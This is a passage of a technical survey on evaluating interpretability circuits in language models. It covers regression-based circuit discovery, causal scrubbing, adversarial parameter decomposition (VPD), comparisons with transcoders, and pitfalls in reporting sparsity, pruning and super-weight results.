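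Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, go further from the model and fit a statistical surrogate to it. Their method, CircuitLasso, runs the model once on each of many inputs and records the activations of neurons, heads or SAE features. It then tries to predict each part's activation from those of earlier parts, using a weighted sum. With the recorded activations in a matrix $X$, it looks for the table of coefficients $A$ that minimises

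$$\|X - A^\top X\|^2 + \lambda \|A\|_1$$

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which pushes most of them to zero. Only earlier parts may predict later ones, and each nonzero coefficient becomes an edge. The search needs no ablations or backward passes, so it is fast enough for SAEs with tens of thousands of features.

On small transformers whose correct circuits are known, CircuitLasso did about as well as EAP-IG and EAP, which intervene on the model. Averaged over 16 artificial tasks and a name-completion task, CircuitLasso got 3.16 edges wrong, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for EAP. Most of CircuitLasso's errors were missing edges. It took 16 seconds per task, while EAP-IG took 49 and EAP took 34.

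An edge in this surrogate means that one activation helps to predict another, which can be true even if neither influences the other. Suppose a feature in layer 1 has the value $x$, and a feature in layer 2 has the value $2x$ but no later layer uses it. A feature in layer 3 also has the value $2x$, computed directly from layer 1. The regression can predict the layer 3 feature perfectly with a coefficient of 2 on the layer 1 feature or 1 on the layer 2 feature. The penalty favours the smaller coefficient, so the surrogate has an edge from the layer 2 feature, even though that feature has no effect on layer 3. Rescaling the features first would only make the two coefficients equal, so the penalty would favour neither.

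Yin and colleagues found connections of this kind when they applied the method to GPT-2 small, using 8,551 sentences from a collection about grammar. Some paths seemed sensible, such as one in which a feature for words ending in "-self" persisted through five layers. But the circuit also connected a feature for hunger and thirst to one for "-self". The researchers call this a spurious correlation and attribute it to the two ideas often appearing in the same sentences. They say the surrogate is a first approximation and its coefficients are not exact causal effects.

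They also tested the circuits' faithfulness and completeness. When they ablated nodes, the circuits did about as well as those from an established method that intervenes on the model. They ablated edges too, but these edges are only coefficients in the regression. No single connection in GPT-2 corresponds to one of them, so even a perfect result would not show that information in the model travels along those paths. The node test is easier to interpret, because SAE features can at least be removed from the model's activations.

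Their practical application does not use the edges between layers. They trained a classifier on short biographies in which profession and gender were strongly linked, to predict each person's profession from SAE features in a single layer. They then identified the features related to gender and set them to zero. In Pythia-70M, this raised accuracy on balanced data from 61.9% to 90.5%, and retraining the classifier raised it to 94.2%. The method took about a seventh as long as the established one. The researchers present this as a demonstration that the features are useful, and credit the gain to the features, not to the circuit.

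## Testing many removals instead of one

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it at once. A search only has to find parts that work under that one removal, and the nonsense task showed how easily it can succeed for the wrong reasons. Researchers can make the test harder by varying what they remove from run to run.

### Swapping values that should be equivalent

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced a test of this kind, *Causal Scrubbing*. It treats an explanation as a claim about which activations researchers can replace with values from other inputs without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers then make those replacements and check whether the behaviour changes.

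The explanation of string closing, for example, says that one neuron carries the kind of quotation mark and nothing else that matters. A researcher could test this in four steps:

1. Choose a prompt with an open double-quoted string.
2. Replace the neuron's activation with its value on another prompt with an open double-quoted string, whatever else that prompt contains.
3. Replace the activations that the explanation calls irrelevant with their values on a random prompt, which may have a single-quoted string or none.
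4. Repeat this with many prompts and replacements, and compare the average loss with the intact model's.

Mean ablation has no equivalent of step 2, because it doesn't replace the values of the circuit's own nodes. Suppose the neuron's exact value also reflects the length of the string, and a later part of the network uses this information. The circuit passes under mean ablation because the neuron keeps its true value. Causal scrubbing replaces that value with one from a string of a different length, so the loss rises and the explanation fails.

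Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues say in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* that causal scrubbing tests what information is present at every part of a model and how the model combines it. Explanations that make more claims are tested with more swaps of values between prompts. If an explanation treats two neurons as a single unit, the researcher takes both values from the same prompt. If it treats them as carrying separate information, the researcher can take the values from different prompts, and any hidden dependence between the neurons will raise the loss. Redwood Research used the method to refine its accounts of how a small language model continues repeated sequences and how another model decides whether a row of parentheses is balanced.

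Causal scrubbing can miss some errors because it replaces all the supposedly irrelevant parts on every run. If two omitted parts cancel each other out and both take their values from the same random prompt, they may cancel on that prompt too.

### Any combination, to any degree

Parameter decomposition uses a stricter test. It writes a network's weights as a sum of simple components and labels a few of them as important for each input. Researchers ablate a component by multiplying it by a number between 0 and 1, where 0 removes it completely and 0.5 leaves it at half strength. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) requires the model's output to stay the same when the unimportant components are ablated in any combination and to any degree.

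Three components labelled unimportant can be kept or removed in eight combinations, but the usual test covers only the one in which all three are removed. Allowing partial removal makes the number of combinations infinite. If two components cancel each other out, the usual test misses them, but they count as important under the stricter rule, which covers every combination, because removing only one changes the output.

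Bushnaq and colleagues use an invented decomposition that works like a lookup table to show why the usual test is too weak. For every text in the training data, they make up a component that alone produces the model's output on that text. They label it important on that text and unimportant on all others. They then add a last component so that all the components sum to the model's real weights, and label it unimportant everywhere.

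The components of this decomposition add up to the right weights, and each text needs only one of them. When all the others are removed, that component still reproduces the model's output exactly. But the decomposition explains nothing, because someone could build it without looking inside the model, and it would not work on a new text.

Suppose a model has a single weight of 2, so it doubles its input, and the training inputs are 1, 2 and 3. The lookup table has a component of 2 for each input, plus a last component of −4 to make the total 2. On the input 1, the first component alone gives the right answer, 2. But if the researcher also leaves on the second component, which is supposed to make no difference, the weight and the answer both become 4. A decomposition with a single component of 2, important on every input, would pass this test.

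The stricter rule also lets researchers combine explanations. Suppose the components in the set $S_1$ explain the output on the input $x_1$, and those in $S_2$ explain the output on $x_2$. Keeping both sets should then work for both inputs:

$$f(x_1 \mid S_1) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \qquad\qquad f(x_2 \mid S_2) \approx f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2)$$

Here $f(x \mid S)$ is the network's output on $x$ when only the components in $S$ remain. In principle, researchers could merge explanations of single sentences into an account of how the model closes brackets, then merge such accounts into larger ones. With the lookup table, even the first merge would give wrong answers.

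### From toy models to a language model

The first method of this family, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), appeared in 2025. Each of its components took as much memory as the whole network. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), from the same year, used much smaller components. It also trained a second network to predict which components each input needs, and tested those predictions with random partial removals.

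Both methods were mainly for toy models. When the team tried SPD on language models, they found removing supposedly unimportant pieces in the worst possible combination could make the output worse than random guessing. Their new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD, because APD was already taken), includes such removals in its training. Goodfire, an interpretability company, released it in April 2026 with collaborators from the research programme MATS.

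VPD splits each weight matrix $W$ into rank-one matrices called subcomponents:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each subcomponent takes the dot product of its input with the vector $V_c$ and outputs the vector $U_c$ multiplied by the result. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that share the same dimensions. The remainder $\Delta$ is whatever the subcomponents don't capture, and VPD always treats it as unimportant.

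A second network takes the model's activations as input and predicts a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent at every text position. A value of 0 means that removing the subcomponent at that position should leave the output unchanged, and 1 means that removing it should change the output. The network's input also includes later tokens, because a subcomponent at one position can affect later predictions. Its stated dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the model that VPD decomposes. It is important to test the values of $g$ because the large network that produces them is itself unexplained.

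To test them, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask value

$$m = g + (1 - g)\, r$$

where $r$ is any number from 0 to 1. If $g$ is 1, the mask is always 1. If $g$ is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1, and if $g$ is 0.3, it can be anything from 0.3 to 1. Setting every $r$ to 0 removes as much as the importances allow, and setting every $r$ to 1 leaves everything on. Whatever the values of $r$, the masked network should give nearly the same output as the original.

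#### Random and worst-case masks

Nobody can try every mask, so VPD chooses them in two ways. Stochastic ablation draws each $r$ uniformly at random. Adversarial ablation uses gradient ascent to find the values that push the output furthest from the original model's.

Random draws can miss a serious weakness. Suppose 100 subcomponents have an importance of 0. Half of them each raise the right answer's lead by 0.1 and the other half each lower it by 0.1, so together they have no effect. Random masks typically shift the lead by only about 0.3, because most of the changes cancel out. An adversary can shift it by 5 by removing one half and keeping the other.

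An adversary with no restrictions could exploit quirks of a single text. During training, VPD therefore carries the adversary's choices over from one batch of texts to the next and updates them only three times per batch. For evaluation, the adversary starts afresh but must use the same choices for every text in the batch. Both restrictions favour choices that exploit flaws affecting many texts.

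#### The five training goals

VPD adjusts the subcomponents and the importance network together to minimise

$$0.5\,L_{\text{adv}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{stoch}} + 0.0002\,L_{\text{imp}} + 0.0001\,L_{\text{freq}} + 10^7 L_{\Delta}$$

- $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the KL divergence from the original model's output under adversarial masks.
- $L_{\text{stoch}}$ is the same divergence under random masks. It keeps training from stalling early on and from concentrating only on the worst cases.
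- $L_{\text{imp}}$ adds up $g^p$ over all subcomponents, which pushes importances towards 0.
- $L_{\text{freq}}$ penalises subcomponents that are important on many tokens.
- $L_{\Delta}$ is the average squared size of the entries in the remainders, which pushes the subcomponents to add up to the real weights.

The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At first, two importances of 0.5 add a total of 0.5 to the penalty, less than the 1 added by a single importance of 1. By the end they add about 1.5, so the penalty is lower when one subcomponent clearly matters than when two half matter.

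VPD's frequency penalty discourages combining unrelated jobs in one subcomponent. In some decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that a subcomponent did one job when its input was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. The penalty for a subcomponent that is fully important on $s$ tokens is proportional to $s \log_2(1+s)$. This expression equals 889 for one subcomponent that is important on 127 tokens, and totals 756 for two that are important on 63 tokens each. Splitting the jobs therefore lowers the penalty, even though the total number of uses is almost the same.

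### How well the decomposition holds up

The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of varied text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, leaving out the embedding and unembedding matrices. By the end, 9,972 subcomponents were still live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. An average of 205 of these, or 2.1%, had an importance above 0 at each position in a text. This does not mean that the model uses 2.1% of its parameters.

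The researchers measured each masked model's loss on next-token prediction. They also converted each loss into pretraining compute recovered, the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it first reached the same loss. A score of 27% means that the masked model predicts text only as well as the original did 27% of the way through its training.

| What remains | Cross-entropy | Compute recovered |
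|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with $g$ above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with $g$ above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Each subcomponent scaled by $g$ | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only subcomponents with $g$ above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A model improves very slowly late in training, so a rise of only 0.01 in the loss corresponds to 18% less training compute. This is why the figures of 8% to 12% look worse than the losses do. At a loss of 2.94, the masked model typically gives the correct token about four fifths of the probability that the original gives it, which is a noticeable but moderate drop.

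For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. They know of no other method with a published figure, and they warn that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally well.

Together, the subcomponents with an importance of 0 contribute something to the model's predictions. The loss is 2.84 under random masks, which leave these subcomponents at half strength on average, and 2.94 when they are removed fully.

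The researchers say they could easily have improved the figure of 2.94 to an almost perfect result by training on masks that keep only the important subcomponents. They chose not to because the better score would not have meant that the decomposition captured more of the model's computation. Scores for learned masks have the same weakness.

The results under adversarial masks depend heavily on how long the adversary searches. The researchers measured the KL divergence from the original model on 128 texts of 512 tokens.

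| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 steps the masked model is damaged, but the text it produces is not complete nonsense. After 160 steps it does far worse than a guess that gives all 50,277 tokens the same probability, which would have a divergence of at most 10.8. A divergence of 25 or 40 means that the masked model is confidently wrong, even though the adversary weakened only subcomponents that were supposed to be at least partly dispensable. The adversary also had to make the same choices on all 128 texts, so the damage does not come from a trick that works on only one of them.

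Training against an adversary did help. An otherwise identical decomposition trained without the adversary had a higher loss, especially when the researchers almost completely removed the unimportant subcomponents. But the researchers acknowledge that VPD is less robust than they would like, and think a better adversary in training could improve it substantially.

### Two graphs for one bracket

An ordinary prompt still involves hundreds of important subcomponents, too many to study one by one. To explain a single prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore prune again. They leave the subcomponents unchanged and learn new importances for that prompt, keeping as few subcomponents as possible while the correct token stays likely.

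On the prompt `< u , v`, the model gives the closing bracket `>` a probability of 0.547. Pruning in the usual way, by removing everything unimportant at once, left a graph of 14 subcomponents. This graph predicts `>` correctly under its own masks but fails completely under adversarial ones. Pruning with random and adversarial masks instead left 158 subcomponents.

The small graph does include parts that the model uses. Its main path carries information about the opening bracket through attention in layer 2 to the MLPs in layers 2 and 3. Two of the small graph's MLP subcomponents also have the strongest direct influence on `>` in the large graph. Removing both from the intact model cuts the probability of `>` from 0.547 to 0.046. The model's predictions shift towards other closing marks, such as a round bracket, so it still seems to retain the information that something is open, but not what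 kind of bracket it is.

In the large graph, attention moves information about the bracket in layers 1, 2 and 3. The layers work partly in sequence, because what layer 2 attends to depends partly on what layer 1 has already moved. To check whether layer 1 matters, the researchers removed the graph's layer 1 attention outputs at the final position from the intact model. The probability of `>` fell to 0.015, so the model could hardly make the prediction without them. Removing the same subcomponents from the graph lowered the probability to 0.021 under adversarial masks. The usual test, which keeps only the graph's important subcomponents, left it at about 1.000 after the same removal and would therefore have suggested that layer 1 was unnecessary.

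The pattern was similar for "The princess lost", where the intact model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The table shows the probability of "her" with each graph.

| How the graph was pruned | Subcomponents | Important parts only | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With everything unimportant removed at once | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| With random and adversarial masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

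The six subcomponents form two short paths. One carries the fact that the princess is female, and the other responds to the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. They correspond almost exactly to the strongest parts of the two main paths in the large graph. They also predict "her" after "The lady lost", so a modest test on a new prompt would not have exposed the problem either. They lack the parts that hold back other predictions. Pruning with random masks alone did not solve this. The resulting graph had 14 subcomponents and still fell below 0.0005 under adversarial masks.

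The large graph also differs from the model, giving "her" a probability of 1.000 while the model gives it 0.586. This is because the researchers' pruning rewarded a high probability for the right word rather than agreement with the model. The adversary was fairly weak. It had only four steps of search and could choose masks only for subcomponents that were already important on the prompt, while the rest got random masks. It still lowered the probability to 0.443.

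Bushnaq and colleagues believe the same problem affects much of the research that finds circuits by masking. Their demonstrations cover only a few prompts in one small model, so they can't show how common it is. A failure under adversarial masks also shows only that some combination of the omitted parts can change the prediction, perhaps one that never arises naturally. Removing layer 1 gives better evidence that a small graph can mislead, because the rest of the model was running normally in that test.

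### Compared with transcoders

Replacing all four MLP layers at once with VPD raised the model's loss less than replacing them with either single-layer or cross-layer transcoders at the same sparsity. This was true whether sparsity was measured by the number of active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP layer, or total parameters in the active parts.

However, VPD is trained to reproduce the model's final output, while transcoders are normally trained to reproduce the output of each layer. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders to match the final output too, VPD no longer generally outperformed them.

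The results depended on whether the replacements received activations from the original model, which the researchers call clean inputs, or activations that already contained errors from earlier replacements. The table shows the rise in loss for single-layer transcoders and for VPD. The rise was smallest when a transcoder ran as it had in training.

| Method | Tested on clean inputs | Tested with earlier errors passed on |
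|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with errors passed on | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

A transcoder that accurately imitated its MLP layer would do well in both columns. These transcoders seem instead to have learned to compensate for the particular errors present during training. Transcoders trained one layer at a time did better, with a rise of 0.13 to 0.19 when they replaced a single layer and 0.56 to 0.99 when they replaced all four. VPD was rarely the best in a given setting, but it was much more consistent. It is trained under many kinds of partial removal, and its parts add up to the original weights, so it is less able to substitute a different calculation.

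VPD also seems less prone to splitting one mechanism into many narrow ones, as the lookup table does to an extreme. The researchers varied the number of subcomponents available from half the usual number to four times as many, and VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time. These were counted slightly differently from the 9,972 reported earlier. The number of features that transcoders used grew roughly in line with the number available. In a single-layer transcoder with 4,000 features, 57% of the features had more than one close match in a version with 32,000. When the smallest and largest versions of VPD were compared in the same way, 2.7% of subcomponents had more than one close match.

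To compare readability, the researchers showed a language model several texts on which a part was active and one on which it was not, and asked the model to pick the odd one out. VPD's subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoders on this test once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, and better than transcoders trained on the final output.

Separate training runs of VPD found rather different subcomponents. The researchers matched each subcomponent with its nearest counterpart from another run and measured their cosine similarity. The average was 0.48 for the vectors that subcomponents write and 0.52 for those they read, compared with 0.81 for the features of ordinary single-layer transcoders. For whole subcomponents it was only 0.28, though well above the 0.01 before training. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.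 If so, the subcomponents from one run are one valid way to divide up the model's work, and another good method could find different ones.

### How much robustness is enough

A decomposition that no adversary could break might have to be long. In a network in superposition, even idle mechanisms add a little interference, which normally mostly cancels out, like the effects of the 100 subcomponents in the earlier example. An adversary can keep the interference that pushes one way and remove the rest, so that it adds up. To withstand this, a decomposition would have to label nearly every idle mechanism important, and the explanation would no longer be sparse.

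VPD may also be stricter than necessary because its subcomponents are so small. If two subcomponents belong to the same mechanism, they only need to be removable together, but the adversary can remove one without the other. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to group subcomponents into larger components, but they apply it only after training, so the groups don't limit what the adversary can remove. They don't know whether this causes real problems.

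They have no complete answer to how much robustness to require, but they suggest starting with removals that someone might want to make. Suppose an engineer wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing subcomponents that matter only in texts about biology. The model should then behave as before on other subjects. This choice of subcomponents is unlikely to match the interference on some unrelated text, and if it did, the edit would probably go wrong on that text and few others. A flaw that affected many texts would matter much more.

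The researchers tried one edit of their own, on a subcomponent that was active almost only on the first characters of emoticons such as `:)`. They changed its output so that the model would predict the letter "o" and complete a surprised face. This worked but had some side effects elsewhere. Training a small set of extra weights on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. The researchers picked this task because the relevant subcomponents seemed unusually specialised, so this edit is weak evidence of how reliable others would be.

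They think idle mechanisms play a small part in computing the output, so a short description that omits them is only mostly faithful. It still predicts what the model will do in almost all the cases people care about, and they think having a shorter description is usually worth the small loss of accuracy.

That seems a reasonable standard for the harmless interference in their theoretical example, but it is less clear that it covers the failures after 160 and 320 steps, where a single set of removals ruined the output on a whole batch of texts. Some of those removals may be too contrived to matter in practice. But researchers who want to combine explanations must at least be able to keep the subcomponents that matter for several texts and remove the rest without ruining the output. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for this. They suggest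 that future adversaries could concentrate on such combinations by switching on subcomponents important for other texts in the same batch.

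## What a fraction of parameters does and does not show

Papers about circuits often give percentages. Bushnaq and colleagues, for example, found that 2.1% of live subcomponents were in use at an average position in a text. Such a figure is narrower than the share of a network needed for a behaviour, and its meaning depends on what the researchers counted, what they divided by and how much text they covered.

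### Counting and dividing

The 2.1% is 205 divided by the 9,972 live subcomponents. The researchers trained 38,912 subcomponents in total, and 205 is 0.5% of those. This second percentage depends heavily on how many subcomponents they trained. In runs with between half and four times as many, the number in use at each position and the accuracy of the result stayed roughly constant. If 205 were in use in every run, they would make up 1.1% of the total in the smallest run and 0.13% in the largest, even though the model was the same.

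Dividing by the number of live subcomponents avoids this problem, but the result depends on how "live" is defined. The total of 9,972 depends on a cut-off for average importance. When the researchers compared runs, they instead counted subcomponents that were active at least once in a million tokens, which gave 6,500 to 7,000. Using that total would raise the 2.1% to about 3%.

None of these figures is a share of the model's parameters. VPD leaves out the table of about 39 million weights that the model uses for both embedding and unembedding, and decomposes only the matrices that hold the other 28 million.

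Even within those matrices, a subcomponent is the outer product of two vectors rather than a subset of the weights. An MLP matrix in this model measures 768 by 3,072, so the two vectors have 768 and 3,072 entries. Together they contain 3,840 numbers, which is 0.16% of the number of weights in the matrix. But every entry of their product can be nonzero, so removing the subcomponent can change all 2.36 million weights.

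Other units raise similar problems. Gao and colleagues count a single neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel as three nodes and two edges. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, 2026) reports that masking 3 to 10 neurons destroys a model's language ability, and that these neurons make up about 10⁻⁸ of its parameters. In a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, one MLP neuron has about 12,000 weights, so three neurons have about 37,000, or 5 in a million parameters. Qin's much smaller figure seems to come from counting each neuron as one parameter.

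Removing a large percentage of some weights can also mean removing only a small percentage of the model. *QK-Wanda* (2026) pruned only the query and key matrices of attention layers. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, average accuracy on seven tasks was 71.6% with half of these weights removed and 71.8% with 80% removed. But query and key matrices hold only about 9% of the weights in such a model, so removing 80% of them removes about 7% of the model's weights.

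### One token, one task or all text

The model uses an average of 205 subcomponents at a single position. Different positions use different subcomponents, and every live one is used somewhere in the data. If each position used a random 2.1% of the live subcomponents, half of them would have been used after 34 positions, and nearly all by the end of a 512-token text. In practice, some are used almost constantly and others rarely, so the total grows more slowly, but we can't calculate how much more slowly from the 2.1% alone.

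A circuit for a whole task, such as those of Gao and colleagues, has to include everything that any part of the task needs. Its size is a total for many prompts, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2.1%, which is an average for one token. Adding up the percentages for separate tasks doesn't give the share of the network they need together, because tasks may use the same parameters. If 100 tasks each need 1% of a network, they might all need the same 1%, or together they might need all of it.

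### Enough to work and enough to break

Researchers can look for the smallest set of parts that is enough to produce a behaviour, or for the smallest set whose removal breaks it. These two sets can differ greatly in size.

In one hypothetical network of 1,000 weights, the answer depends on a single chain of 10 weights, and the other 990 do nothing. In a second network of the same size, each weight contributes one vote for the right answer, and the network gives that answer if it gets more than 500 of the 1,000 possible votes.

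| Network | Smallest set that is enough | Smallest set whose removal breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| One path | 10 weights (1%) | 1 weight (0.1%) |
| Majority vote | 501 weights (50.1%) | 500 weights (50%) |

If removing weights never restores the behaviour, then removing a group of weights breaks it exactly when the group includes at least one weight from every set that is enough to produce the behaviour. In the first network, every such set contains the whole path, so removing any weight on the path breaks the behaviour. In the second network, any 501 weights are enough, so breaking the behaviour requires leaving 500 or fewer. If the first network had a second copy of its path, 10 weights would still be enough, but breaking the behaviour would require removing two weights, one from each copy.

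Neither number measures how much the behaviour depends on the rest of the network. Suppose the path in the first network gives the right answer a lead of 3 logits, and researchers count the behaviour as intact if the lead is at least 3. If each of the other 990 weights adds 0.002 to the lead instead of nothing, the full network's lead rises to 4.98, and about 40% of it comes from outside the path. The path is still the smallest set of weights that keeps the behaviour intact on its own, and removing one of its weights still breaks the behaviour, so the two counts remain 10 and 1.

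They also do not show how well a network survives random damage. If someone removes 100 weights at random, the first network has a 35% chance of keeping its path, while the second always keeps its majority.

### How many weights compression can remove

Engineers prune language models to make them cheaper to run while keeping them useful on text in general, so their results cover far more than one task. They usually measure the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy. A perplexity of 5.47, for example, means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 1/5.47, or about 18%.

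According to *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026), two methods from 2023, SparseGPT and Wanda, made it practical to remove about half of a large model's weights in one step without retraining. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes methods that adjust the remaining weights to compensate, such as SparseGPT, from methods that leave them unchanged, such as Wanda. Only the second kind directly tests whether some of the original weights are enough on their own.

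However, the removed half of the weights does contribute to accuracy. According to *AutoAssumption* (2026), LLaMA-7B's average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.4% to 55.2% when Wanda removed half of its weights.

More recent methods remove far more, but they also train the surviving weights. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, estimate how much the loss would rise if they removed a weight $w_i$:

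$$s_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\, v_i\, w_i^2$$

Here $v_i$ is a running average of the squared slope of the loss with respect to that weight, which the training software already keeps. The method removes the weights with the lowest scores across the whole model, trains the rest, and repeats until it reaches the target. The table shows perplexities for LLaMA-2-7B, which has a perplexity of 5.47 before any weights are removed.

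| Weights removed | SparseGPT alone | SparseGPT, then training | Gradual pruning with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 26.0 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| 90% | 1,514 | 13.4 | 11.6 |
| 95% | 5,619 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| 99% | No valid result | 35.5 | 19.7 |

With 1% of its weights left, the gradually pruned model still typically gives the correct token a probability of about 5%. This does not show that the original model used only 1% of its weights, because the remaining weights were trained further, on 524 million tokens, and no longer have their original values. When Jang and colleagues used only 67 million tokens, from a different dataset, the perplexity at 95% removal was 24.3 instead of 13.5. Both runs kept the same number of weights, so the difference must come from the training and its effect on which weights remained.

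Perplexity also understates what the models lose. Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, pruned the same model gradually while training a small set of corrections to its weights. Its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.2% to 49.2% with 70% of the weights removed, and to 38.8% with 90% removed. In the same comparison, a model ruined by pruning with Wanda (perplexity 6,477) still scored 32.6%, so 38.8% represents little remaining ability.

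Jang and colleagues report similar losses, especially in mathematical reasoning and open-ended question answering. They also found that their pruned models only narrowly outperformed small dense models with a comparable number of weights. Much of what survives extreme pruning may therefore be what any small model can learn, so its survival is weak evidence that the large model was not using the removed weights.

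### Single weights that matter

Removing one well-chosen weight can damage a model more than carefully removing half of its weights. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found single weights whose removal raised a model's perplexity about a thousandfold.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment on five models, using the weights that Yu and colleagues had identified. In Mistral-7B, setting one weight to zero made the perplexity infinite and lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, from 80.3% to 25.6%, about what guessing would give. In OLMo-7B, zeroing two weights raised the perplexity from 9.6 to 42,024 but lowered ARC-Easy accuracy only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The researchers explain that a model can still pick the most likely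 of four fixed answers after losing much of its ability to generate text.

They found no effect in five other models and concluded that the phenomenon is not universal. But in those models they removed the weights with the largest absolute values, whereas Yu and colleagues had looked for weights that cause extremely large activations. The result shows that a large weight need not be critical, but these models may still have critical weights among those that were not removed.

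A critical weight may carry little information about the input. Subramanian and colleagues cite earlier work in which extreme activations stayed constant whatever the input, and Yu and colleagues traced such activations to these weights. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights caused the largest activations in all 1,000 text samples that Subramanian and colleagues tried. Later layers may rely on this constant value. Zeroing the weight would then ruin every task without showing where the model performs any of them.

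A training experiment supports the same conclusion. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 weights in OLMo-1B that they ranked highest, and accuracy fell from 60.7% to 26.3%. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same type of layer raised accuracy to 64.2%, though they ran this comparison only once. The weights that do the most damage when removed were therefore a poor choice for teaching the model a new ability.

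### What a loss threshold hides

Jang and colleagues' results can support very different claims about sparsity, depending on how high a perplexity is acceptable. Among the levels they tested with the same model and pruning method, 30% of the weights are enough to keep perplexity below 8, 10% to keep it below 12, and 1% to keep it below 20.

How much the loss rises when weights are removed depends on how many remain. On a curve of size against loss, with loss converted to cross-entropy, removing the first 70% of the weights raises the loss by 0.32. Going from 30% to 10% of the weights adds 0.43, and going from 5% to 1% adds 0.38, so removing 4% of the weights near the end of the curve raises the loss almost as much as removing 20% did earlier.

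A curve can also show whether there is a natural boundary between weights that matter and weights that do not. *AutoAssumption* gives perplexities of 5.70, 5.82, 6.00 and 6.39 for LLaMA-7B after Wanda removed 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of its weights. After the first 10%, each further 10% removed raises the cross-entropy, first by 0.02, then by 0.03 and 0.06. The cross-entropy rises smoothly, so any threshold that marks some of these weights as unnecessary is the researcher's choice.

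A single threshold can even reverse a comparison between models. Here are two invented models with circuits for the same task.

| Nodes in circuit | Loss in model A | Loss in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 80 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Among the circuit sizes shown, the smallest that reaches a target loss of 0.20 has 10 nodes in model A and 40 in model B, so A looks four times as sparse. At a target of 0.15, the smallest has 80 nodes in A and still 40 in B, so A looks half as sparse. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing circuits at many target losses. They also find that adding enough edges can make circuits in their sparse models arbitrarily accurate.

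Even a full curve of this kind measures only how well a circuit performs alone. Yan and colleagues therefore plot a second curve, which shows how much performance the model loses as they remove more of the chosen units.

### Counting bits

Another way to measure an explanation is by its description length, the number of bits needed to write it down. Listing which subcomponents are in use at one position means picking out one of all the possible sets of 205, which takes

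$$\log_2 \binom{9972}{205} \approx 1{,}400 \text{ bits}$$

Choosing the same 205 from all 38,912 subcomponents would take about 1,800 bits. Including the dead subcomponents cuts the percentage from 2.1% to 0.5%, so the explanation looks four times as sparse, even though it takes more bits to specify.

The same thing happens with sparse weights. As Gao and colleagues note, the number of bits needed to specify which weights are nonzero grows roughly with the number of nonzero weights times the logarithm of the total. Specifying a million nonzero weights takes about 8 million bits in a model with 100 million weights and about 11 million in a model with a billion. The larger model has a tenth of the fraction of nonzero weights, but they can be arranged in more ways, so it can represent more.

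Measuring a list in bits also makes it easier to judge whether the list is short. Naming the token at one position takes less than 16 bits, because the vocabulary has 50,277 entries. Listing the subcomponents in use at that position takes about 90 times as many. A more efficient code could reduce this number by exploiting regularities in how subcomponents occur together. VPD's importance network can compute the list from the text, but then the description would have to include that network, which is larger than the model.

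The list also does not describe the subcomponents themselves. Writing out all the live ones would take between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on how many belong to the larger MLP matrices, while the original matrices contain 28 million. The complete decomposition may therefore be no shorter than the weights it explains, although studying one position takes less than a million of its numbers.

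Description length can replace a fixed loss threshold with a trade-off between size and accuracy. In a common version, the total for $n$ test examples is

$$\text{bits to describe the circuit} + \frac{n \times \text{cross-entropy}}{\ln 2}$$

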